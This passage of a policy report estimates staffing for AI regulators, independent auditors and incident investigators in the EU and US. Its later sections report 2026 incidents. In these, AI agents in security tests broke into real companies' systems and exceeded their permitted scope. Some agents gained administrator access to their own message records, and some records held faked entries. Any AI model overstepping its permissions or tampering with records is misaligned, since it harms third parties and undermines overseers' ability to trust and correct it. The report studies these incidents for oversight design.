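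If each of the 27 EU countries hired ten specialists who could examine an AI system, that would take 270 people, nearly four times as many as the AI Office's two enforcement units have. Small countries could share specialists, but each would still need someone who speaks its language to deal with local companies and courts.

For now, national authorities have less to do than originally planned. They must enforce bans on certain practices, such as manipulative systems, and new rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes. Their biggest task, supervising high-risk systems, has been postponed. It will start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. According to a presentation by the Council of the EU, the law treats no system as high-risk until then, and related duties have no practical effect. The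 law therefore requires almost no staff for this work today, but the number required will jump at each of the two dates.

Authorities have little time to hire despite the delay, though a finance ministry might treat it as a reason to wait. If recruitment takes nine months and training another six, an authority that wants qualified inspectors in December 2027 would have to start recruiting by September 2026. The second stage of enforcement may be easier to staff, because regulators of medical devices and machinery already employ inspectors who know the products and the companies. These inspectors will still need training in AI.

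### California and New York

State laws on frontier AI create far less work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to send incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General can sue over violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General brings the cases. Neither law sets a staffing level, and neither state appears to have published how many people do this work.

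A state might need only about one full-time analyst to read what AI developers file. Suppose its law covers ten developers, and each submits a safety plan that takes a specialist ten days to study and four summaries a year that take three days each. The reading would then take 10 × (10 + 12) = 220 working days a year. That analyst could not find out whether the documents are true, and a single lawsuit over a false safety claim could take several lawyers and outside experts a year or more. Attorneys general can move lawyers over from other cases but have few AI researchers to move, so a count of AI staff would understate their legal strength but not their technical strength.

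A US federal bill proposed by Senators Schatz and Warner in September 2026 would go further by creating a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. To impose those penalties, the board would need investigators as well as staff to read reports.

### Comparison with nuclear, aviation and bank regulators

Regulators of other dangerous or complicated industries have far more staff for each company they oversee. The table's figures for American regulators are rounded. The nuclear and banking figures cover 2024, and the aviation figures cover the period around 2020.

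| Regulator | Staff | What they oversee | Staff per site or firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | 54 nuclear power plants, plus other users of nuclear material | 52 |
| Federal Aviation Administration's Boeing office | 45 | One aircraft maker | 45 |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | 3,500 | 1,000 banks | 3.5 |
| European AI Office, compliance and safety units (2026) | 71 | More than 30 model developers | About 2 |

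The nuclear ratio is too high as a guide, because the same staff also license new reactors and regulate the use of radioactive material in hospitals and industry. In the EU, a developer can release an AI model without the AI Office's approval, so the Office doesn't need hundreds of engineers to review designs in advance. At the nuclear ratio of 52 staff per developer, the Office would have about 1,560 people for 30 developers. At the banking ratio it would have 105, close to the number it expects to have after its planned hiring.

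The banking average is also misleading, because most American banks are small and see their examiners only occasionally, while the largest have teams of examiners who work inside the bank all year. In 2012, about 70 examiners from the Comptroller's office and 40 from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. A handful of frontier developers are probably more like JPMorgan than like a small-town bank. Giving the five largest developers 110 examiners each would take 550 people.

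Even 110 examiners can overlook an important part of a company. In the same year, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London, and neither agency had assigned any of its resident examiners to that unit. Inspectors at an AI company would make a similar mistake if they checked every public release but not a more capable model doing research inside the company.

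Nuclear regulators use resident inspectors in a more focused way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two at each power plant. They have their own access to the site, walk through it, watch the control room, observe tests and read the log of faults. They notice things that a visiting team would miss, such as a warning light that operators have learned to ignore. Visiting specialists do the detailed checks of areas such as fire protection and welding. The commission limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, so that friendship with the operators doesn't affect the inspector's judgement.

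Placing two resident inspectors at each of ten frontier developers would take only 20 people. They could sit in on release decisions and sample internal logs, and might discover long before anyone complained that a team had reviewed only 12 of 90 suspicious logins. They would need support from specialists, as nuclear inspectors do, but this would still cost little compared with what developers spend on a single model. The main obstacle is legal. McNeil notes that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and can demand access to a model for a particular evaluation. Neither power allows it to station an inspector at the company permanently.

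In aviation, the regulator has relied heavily on the manufacturer. About 45 officials in the regulator's Boeing office oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who checked designs on the government's behalf. Investigations after two 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, found that this system had missed serious flaws in the aircraft. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since developers do most of the testing and the AI Office mostly reads what they write. This makes a small staff possible, but only if the staff check enough of the developers' work to make false statements risky.

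### Developers or deployers?

All these comparisons assume that the regulator watches developers, but the companies that use AI, which the law calls deployers, are far more numerous. Suppose 100,000 organisations in the EU use high-risk AI systems and an inspection takes ten working days. Inspecting every organisation each year would take a million working days, or 5,000 inspectors. Inspecting 5 percent of them would take 250 inspectors, about nine per member state. Responding only to complaints would take 25 inspectors if one organisation in 200 received a complaint each year. By the earlier assumption, evaluating a model from each of 30 developers would take 60 people.

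Supervising developers gives more safety per inspector when the fault is in the model, because one correction reaches every customer. It does little about faults that arise in use. In the warehouse case, the freight company gave its agent access to a mailbox the agent didn't need, and testing the model in Brussels would not have revealed this. The number of staff a society needs therefore depends partly on which kind of fault causes more harm, and nobody has good data on this yet.

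The division of work in the EU also depends on who sells the AI. The AI Office supervises the freight company's agent if the company buys it from the developer of the model, but a national authority does if the seller is a software firm that uses someone else's model. If frontier developers come to sell most agents themselves, a lot of work will move from 27 national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels, and staffing plans based on today's market will have put too many posts in the national authorities and too few in Brussels.

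Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, considers whether the European Commission should hand its enforcement powers under the AI Act and two other digital laws to an independent EU agency. The precedent is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which directly supervises a small number of important firms, such as credit rating agencies, and can fine them. The new agency could move engineers and litigators between AI and platform cases as the workload changed. It might also be better protected from trade disputes, since most of the companies facing large fines are American and President Trump has objected to such fines. But setting it up would take years, and in the meantime the AI Office could lose staff to it.

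With so few people, authorities will mostly act on complaints, as AI Founders expects. This works for harms that people notice, like an obviously fake video, but badly for a hiring system that quietly rejects good applicants, because the applicants don't know why they failed. AI could help authorities look for such cases themselves. If deployers had to submit logs, software could screen the logs of all 100,000 deployers and refer the most suspicious 2 percent to inspectors for a five-day check. That would take 2,000 × 5 ÷ 200 = 50 inspectors instead of 5,000. No person would check the other 98,000 deployers, so the authority would need to inspect some of them at random to find out what the software misses.

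## How many independent auditors would be needed?

A regulator with a small staff can cover more companies if independent auditors examine them first. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would require them nationally. Auditing every frontier developer with today's methods would probably take fewer than 200 full-time people. Also auditing the companies that use AI would take thousands.

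### Why an audit is more than a test

Brundage and colleagues treat an audit as a review of a company's claims and practices, with tests as only one part. An accurate test can still give a false picture of the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error.

The warehouse case shows four ways this can happen. Suppose a tester finds that the developer's public model almost never misuses a stray password. The developer may also run a research version with wider permissions, which the tester never saw. A week after the test, the developer may connect the public model to a new tool that changes how the model behaves. The model may be safe in a chat window but not inside the freight company's agent, which chains dozens of actions. Or a thief may copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server and run them without safeguards.

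The auditor therefore examines hardware and management as well as models. Records of how the company used its chips can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned, and interviews can reveal that managers cut corners on internal models.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Auditors look for mistakes and carelessness at every level, and at the upper two they also try to rule out deliberate deception.

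| Level | Duration | Access | Team | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | One small evaluation team | None after the audit |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | A lead auditor, with specialists in areas such as security and biosafety | Some, including checks that the audited model is the one in use |
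| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Automatic alerts, and review of major decisions as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent | Also chips and data centres, at short notice | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Tamper-evident records across all computing systems |

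The developer promised that staff would review every login with a stray password. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy, ask the manager in charge whether staff follow it, and largely trust the answer. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of cases and discover that staff had reviewed only a few. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the backlog grow and could ask to see any other log. An AAL-4 auditor would consider whether the company had forged the log.

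Higher levels also require a wider range of skills. A few evaluation engineers can do most of an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 also needs people who can interview staff and trace a decision through company records. AAL-3 adds researchers who study models' internal workings and engineers who build monitoring systems. AAL-4 adds cryptographers and hardware experts who take chips apart to look for tampering.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Some professions wouldn't call such a limited check an audit.

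### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The hardest part is proving that nothing is missing from the evidence auditors see. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to track how the company used its computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and verified records account for 97, a hidden training run could have used at most 3. But a company could falsify the records, and methods for proving how it used its chips are still at the research stage.

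Auditors also need to see information that a company has good reason to protect. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. These proofs still need too much computing power for large-scale use.

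The third difficulty is keeping the conclusions current. A company can change a safeguard in moments, and auditors don't yet agree on how big a change should trigger a new examination.

The paper suggests that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Until then, closely vetted auditors could partly make up for the missing technology by working inside a company with the same access as its employees, much like resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants. Higher assurance is therefore likely to need more people in the short run.

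### Which laws require audits?

The Illinois audits will check whether developers follow their own published safety plans, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer with a weak plan could therefore pass. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the requirement to the outside audits in the EU's Digital Services Act.

California's law on frontier AI doesn't require audits. New York's legislature included them in its RAISE Act, but NYU Stern reports that negotiators quietly removed them after months of heavy influence from the industry. A separate bill in the New York State Senate proposes third-party verification of large developers.

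In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would make every developer with more than $500 million in revenue hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a government licence. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the IVO would check whether the developer follows its safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little, while an industry critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

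In July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which separates the two checks. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its plan. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan is adequate and report at least every six months. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

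OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still in House committees as of September. If it passes, it could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the state laws the bill is meant to override.

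### An estimate for developers

The number of full-time auditors needed is

auditors = developers × audits per year × person-months per audit ÷ 12

The European AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, so 30 is a reasonable high estimate of the number of developers. Laws with high revenue thresholds would cover fewer, perhaps ten.

The person-months in the table are based on cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues offer "with very high uncertainty". They suggest $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. IFP's figures for the American testing centre imply about $454,000 a year per person, including overheads and computing power. At that rate, the budget for an AAL-1 audit pays for 8 to 16 person-months and the budget for an AAL-2 audit pays for at least 26, so the table uses 12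 and 30. For AAL-3, the table assumes $5 million a year, which pays for a permanent team of 11, or 132 person-months a year. Two audits a year at the lower levels would match the six-monthly reports in the FRONTIER Act.

| Level | Audits per year | Person-months per audit | Auditors for 10 developers | Auditors for 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| AAL-2 | 2 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
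| AAL-3 | Continuous | 132 per year | 110 | 330 |

If five leading developers had AAL-2 audits and the other 25 had AAL-1, as the paper recommends, the work would take 75 people.

The laws imply fewer posts. In Illinois, auditing each of ten developers once a year would take 10 to 25 people, depending on how thorough the audits are. Under the FRONTIER Act, the work would take 35 people. Ten yearly compliance audits at 12 person-months each would take 10 of them, and assessing each of five very large developers twice a year, at 30 person-months per assessment, would take the other 25.

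The AAL-3 figure is the least certain. Teams as large as the one bank regulators kept inside JPMorgan would be ten times bigger and would raise the total for ten developers to 1,100.

AI could reduce all these numbers. If half the work in an AAL-2 audit is running tests and reading logs, and automated auditors cut that half by 80 percent, the 50 people needed for ten developers would fall to 30. But Brundage and colleagues warn that more thorough checks may cancel out such savings as the stakes rise.

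### What if deployers need audits too?

If, as before, 100,000 organisations in the EU use high-risk AI and each needs a yearly audit lasting one person-month, the work would take about 8,300 auditors, more than 100 times the 75 needed for developers. Auditing every five years would take about 1,700, and auditing only the 2,000 riskiest organisations each year would take 167. The number of auditors needed therefore depends far more on which deployers are audited than on anything about frontier developers.

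These would also be different jobs. Someone who audits a hospital's diagnostic system needs to understand how the hospital works and find out whether doctors question the system's advice, but rarely needs to examine the model's internals.

Audits of developers would save deployers some work. If each of the 100,000 organisations spent one day a year checking the underlying model for itself, this would take the equivalent of 500 full-time staff, largely repeating the same checks.

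### How many auditors are there?

The UK government estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance (services that test or certify AI systems or help companies check them). They employed about 12,572 people and earned £1.01 billion. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance.

Very few of these people are likely to audit frontier developers. The revenue is about £80,000 per employee ($107,000 at the exchange rate used earlier), less than a quarter of the assumed cost of a frontier auditor. Lack of access limits the number even more. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the access of an ordinary user, and that only a few had early or privileged access. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a writer from Fathom, the organisation that developed the IVO idea, likewise describes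 only "a few independent labs" doing this work. Probably fewer than ten of them are British firms.

Good figures on these organisations' audit capacity don't seem to exist. Brundage and colleagues want funders to pay for regular estimates, and the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report on it every year. As an illustration, if six organisations had privileged access and 30 technical staff each, and those staff spent a third of their time on audits and the rest on research and building tests, they would supply the equivalent of 60 full-time auditors. That would be enough to fill the FRONTIER Act's 35 posts, but not the 75 that the paper's recommendations would require or the 110 needed for AAL-3 audits of ten developers.

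Conflicts of interest further reduce the supply of auditors, because many experts own shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose their shares.

Limits on income from a single client would be harder to meet. In other industries, auditors often can't get more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees from any one client. At 15 percent, a firm needs at least seven clients. If there are only ten frontier developers and each hires one auditor, no more than one firm could meet the rule through frontier work alone. Other firms would also have to audit deployers or do other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

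Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the government first licensed one with spare capacity. This timing avoids demanding audits that nobody can carry out, but if no organisation qualified, the duty would never start.

Accreditation could help companies find competent auditors outside the few known organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate for individuals, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do technical work under supervision, which would let academics take part. In Britain, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* promised government support for a new profession. A consortium has begun work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). These efforts may help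 more with audits of deployers, where most of the jobs would be.

### Should the audited company pay?

Two AAL-2 audits a year would cost a developer about $2.3 million, less than 0.1 percent of the yearly AI spending that would make it "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Developers can easily afford that, but an auditor who depends on their fees may be reluctant to criticise them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts proved fraudulent, as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

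The FRONTIER Act would let developers pay for the yearly compliance audit, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. It would also bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules would stop a crude bribe, but an auditor would still know that it could lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay.

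One solution would be for a public body to charge every developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. To audit ten developers twice a year at AAL-2, it would need to collect about $23 million. Developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor, but they might get one who knew little about their systems, and a hostile government could use its choice of auditor to punish a company. It might be safer to let developers choose from a list of accredited auditors but make them change auditors every few years.

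Independence also matters less if the evidence is poor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act is a step forward but that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. Even an independent auditor who arrives in December can't find out why managers approved a release in March if nobody wrote down their reasons.

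### Would rapid growth lead to box-ticking?

If an audit organisation doubles its staff every year, half its staff will always have worked there for less than a year. New auditors are likely to rely on checklists. For instance, an auditor might confirm that a safety committee met every month without asking whether it discussed suspicious logins. Brundage and colleagues add that companies tend to aim for whatever an audit measures, and that official standards take years to change while AI can change in months.

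King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license organisations to use their own judgement rather than write detailed technical standards into law. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete. The drawback of this flexibility is that two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same company, and developers will prefer the more lenient auditor.

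A supervisor could measure the problem by giving two auditors the same evidence. If they disagreed about four companies out of ten, a favourable report would depend as much on the choice of auditor as on the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing such figures. Doing so would probably protect better against box-ticking than limiting how fast the profession grows, since a small profession can also be careless.

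### Would liability keep auditors away from risky clients?

Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and a court would hold the auditor responsible for 5 percent of it. The auditor's expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss rises to $1 million, which could consume the entire fee for an AAL-2 audit. A $50 million judgment would bankrupt most small firms. Auditors would therefore have good reason to refuse the clients who most need an audit, as Brundage and colleagues fear.

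The FRONTIER Act would remove most of this risk. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. So an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

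This protection goes too far in one way and not far enough in another. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer could sue its auditor over an honest but damaging report, which the bill does not seem to prevent because its immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe. They recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without creating cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Another compromise would be to cap an auditor's liability for negligence at, say, ten times the fee. With a $1 million fee, the expected loss on the riskier client would fall from $1 million to $200,000, and the auditor would still have a reason to be careful.

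### Who would audit the auditors?

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and because spreading the work limits how much power any one institution has over AI. But they reject a purely private system, since someone has to decide which auditors are competent, inspect their work and punish those who do it badly.

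Brundage and colleagues want an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can bar auditors from this work. A government agency must approve its standards, but the PCAOB can pay its staff more than the government does. The AI version would have similar powers. To protect it from capture, they would draw much of its board from outside the AI and auditing industries and let several governments appoint members.

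The comparison is limited because accounting had long-established rules before the PCAOB existed, so PCAOB inspectors could compare an audit with an agreed standard. There is no such agreement on how much risk from a frontier model is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to each auditor's judgement. An AI version of the PCAOB would have to develop the standards while inspecting auditors against them.

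Such a body would also need skilled staff. Suppose private auditors carry out 20 AAL-2 audits a year for ten developers, and the supervisor repeats four of them to check their quality. At 30 person-months per audit, the 20 audits would take 50 people and the four repeats would take ten. If licensing and reading reports takes another five, the state or its non-profit would need 15 people, about 70 percent fewer than the 50 a government would need to do all the audits itself.

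The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce, rather than an independent board, in charge of licensing. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who could therefore face the same political pressure that has weakened the American testing centre. A board like the PCAOB would be better protected and could offer higher salaries, but it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors it inspects.

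## Who investigates when an AI system causes an incident?

Audits and inspections will miss some faults, and when one causes harm, someone has to find out why. In 2026 no standing agency existed to do this, so the company whose model had caused the incident usually investigated it. Between July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests.

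### The test intrusions of 2026

The models were doing hacking exercises against invented targets, but a configuration error had given them access to the internet. The same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in all three companies' cases.

Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By the next day it had found three intrusions, the oldest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two victims it could reach before publishing had not noticed anything. In August, staff collecting records for METR found a fourth intrusion, from January, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It gave METR eight weeks, with the option of more, and let Anthropic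 employees share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December. Other outsiders had only public traces. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, reports that a member of an online group used these traces to identify a malicious package that one of the models had uploaded.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. A spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. NPR's Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. It is unclear who first noticed the intrusion, or whether anyone independent has seen the records.

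Google's intrusions took place in May, but the company learned of them only at the end of July. It decided that it didn't have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). When it confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, it was one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a lapse, as Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) points out. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that it had made sure the three companies knew, that they had suffered no damage, and that the model's behaviour was not misalignment. Irregular published its own explanation, that the name of an invented company had matched a real web address, but it was not an independent investigator because it had run the tests.

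Government testers can have the same conflict of interest. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 122 tests in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. It found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 of them, and published a report within a week. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the institute's analysis independent. That analysis was independent of Anthropic, but the institute was examining its own tests.

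Outsiders learned most about the OpenAI case. It also differed technically, because OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI first gave them about 285 agent records. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied about 1,300 in all, which led them to revise their report substantially.

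OpenAI agreed the seven questions with the investigators, set the dates they could examine, and could remove non-public information from the report. Their scope did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. METR says the report mentions any other important removals by OpenAI. It also says it considered, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

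### How an investigation works

In the warehouse case, where an agent deleted nine days of stock records, the investigator's first job is to preserve the evidence. The freight company has the agent's logs, the warehouse firm has its server records, and the developer has the exact version of the model, with its settings and instructions. Developers change models often and companies routinely delete old logs, so the investigator may have only days to act. Preserving the evidence takes computer forensics specialists and lawyers who can write orders requiring the companies to keep it.

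METR could not question the main model involved in the OpenAI incident because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Agents had gained administrator access to the system holding their messages before OpenAI copied those messages. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the copied messages but could not rule it out. At least 7 percent of the agent records contained faked entries, although the ones METR found were all small tests.

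Next, the investigator reconstructs the sequence of events. This takes software engineers who can match logs from different systems, and analysts who can estimate what is missing. METR, for example, picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From the results, METR estimated that it had records for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

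Three people could not have read all the records in six days, so AI did much of the reading and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI.

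The investigator then reruns the model under the same conditions, which requires engineers to rebuild the original setting and statisticians to interpret the results. A single run can mislead because a model's choices are partly random. One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that attack, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

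A rare behaviour may not reappear when investigators rerun the model. If it occurs in 1 of every 500 runs, they need about 1,500 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). More common behaviours need far fewer. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the British tests, and 13 reruns would give the same chance of seeing a behaviour that common. Anthropic's original runs took between 10 and 34 hours each, so 1,500 full reruns would be expensive.

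Reruns can also fail because the conditions have changed. An investigator can't let a model attack a real company again, so the rerun has to use a simulation, and the model may behave differently if it notices. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30 percent means for real situations. An easier method restarts the model partway through the original record, but the model may just continue what it was already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about the permitted targets just before the model's next step, the model stopped 90 percent of the time, compared with only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

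The investigator changes one thing at a time to separate the causes. Suppose the warehouse agent deletes the records in 30 of 100 reruns. Without access to the mailbox, it never deletes them. With a clearer instruction it deletes them in 12 of 100 reruns, and with a newer model in 10. The mailbox, the instruction and the model all contributed. But the investigator can't learn from reruns why the freight company connected the mailbox. That requires someone who can interview staff and understands how organisations make mistakes.

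It is especially hard to tell whether the model was at fault. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a bad action alone doesn't prove misalignment, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. Anthropic made the opposite mistake in July, when it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, and that its first account had relied too much on what the model said. Google's statement that its incidents did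 not involve misalignment could be right, but outsiders would need the records to check it.

Finally, the investigator recommends changes, and someone has to check that they are made. Making recommendations takes engineers who know what is practical and people who understand how the companies work. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose their own advisers after their incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tightened its monitoring and set conditions for outside testers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings and help identify changes.

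### Who must report, and to whom?

An investigator can begin only after hearing about an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
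| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 or later) | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread harm, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Authority in the country where the incident happened |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a police or public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
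| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The new office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services |

Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the intrusions, while Google took about seven weeks to confirm its own. Neither delay necessarily broke a rule, because California's threshold is high and people dispute whether the EU's rules cover such incidents. The US has no general federal duty to disclose them. After the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter calling for one, along with federal rules for testing and containment.

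Of these recipients, only the European AI Office has clear powers to investigate how a frontier model behaved, but the staff who would investigate also handle its other enforcement work. The Office has promised to treat reports from whistleblowers and the public confidentially, according to 1848.

California's Office of Emergency Services, whose main job is responding to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports under SB 53. From 2027, it must publish a yearly anonymised summary of them, but the law doesn't require it to investigate any. New York's Department of Financial Services already investigates cybersecurity failures at banks and insurers. Its new AI office could borrow some of those investigators, though they would still need help from people who can rerun a model.

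An early report is also of little use if the company has already lost the evidence. In autumn 2026, the US testing centre published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST lists among its recent work. It covers training and evaluation, the stages at which the 2026 intrusions and the agents' earlier misbehaviour at OpenAI occurred. The warehouse accident happened later, when the system was in use by a customer, the freight company, which would have had to keep the logs.

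### How the US investigates transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 staff and a budget of around $145 million a year. It investigates well over 1,000 accidents a year, most involving small aircraft. One investigator may handle several minor crashes at once, while an airliner crash can occupy a large team for more than a year.

Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the aviation regulator when weak rules contributed to a crash. The department must reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but they can still use much of the underlying factual evidence to decide who is at fault.

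The board also needs the companies' knowledge. Under its "party system", the aircraft maker, the airline and the regulator send technical experts who help to gather facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the board alone decides on the probable cause. In 2024, after a Boeing executive gave journalists details of an open investigation, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation.

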